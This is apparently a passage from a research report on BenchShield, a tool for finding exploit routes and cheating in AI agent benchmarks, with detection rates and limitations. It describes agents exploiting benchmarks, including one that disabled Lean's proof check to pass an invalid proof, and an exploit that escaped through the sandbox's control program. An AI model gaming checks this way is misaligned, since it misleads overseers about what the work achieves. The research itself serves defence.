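The researchers tested BenchShield's pre-run analysis against exploits that people had labelled in 456 agent runs from three benchmarks. They measured the share of complete exploit routes it could find from the task files alone. Over five attempts combined, it found 77% on Terminal-Bench 3, 88% on SkillsBench and 100% on ClawsBench, whose tasks are all variants of one environment. A single attempt found 66%, 73% and 95% on average. BenchJack, an auditing agent using the same language model, found 23%, 25% and 94% over five attempts.

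A sound analysis of the real systems would have found every route. BenchShield covers only the paths in its graph, and it relies on language models for facts such as whether a setup file contains an answer. One exploit escaped through the sandbox's control program, which appeared in none of the task files. These figures also don't count false alarms, so they don't show how many of the reported paths an agent could use.

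The run-time test covered 144 runs. BenchShield gave a definite verdict on 126 and was right about 121 of them, or 96%. If the 18 inconclusive runs count as failures, the figure is 84%. It wrongly reported cheating in three honest runs. None of the 60 runs with a deliberate exploit received the verdict "Checked", but by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as 5%. The exploit runs replayed attacks that people had already identified, so new kinds of attack might escape detection more often.

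Zheng and colleagues also estimated that isolating the verifier in a separate environment would have removed the exploit routes in 82% to 95% of the tasks that breached each of the first four conditions. But none of the six isolation measures they studied stopped a failure from counting as a pass or a verifier from accepting work that didn't meet the benchmark's intent.

In one Terminal-Bench task, an agent had to prove a theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks mathematical proofs. It switched on a debugging option that turns off Lean's central check, and submitted an invalid proof through the permitted route. The verifier ran in isolation and rebuilt the project from scratch, but still awarded full marks. A tester could add a rule that submissions must leave the check on, and search for violations or try to prove that none exist. But someone has to realise the rule is needed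 before either method can test it.
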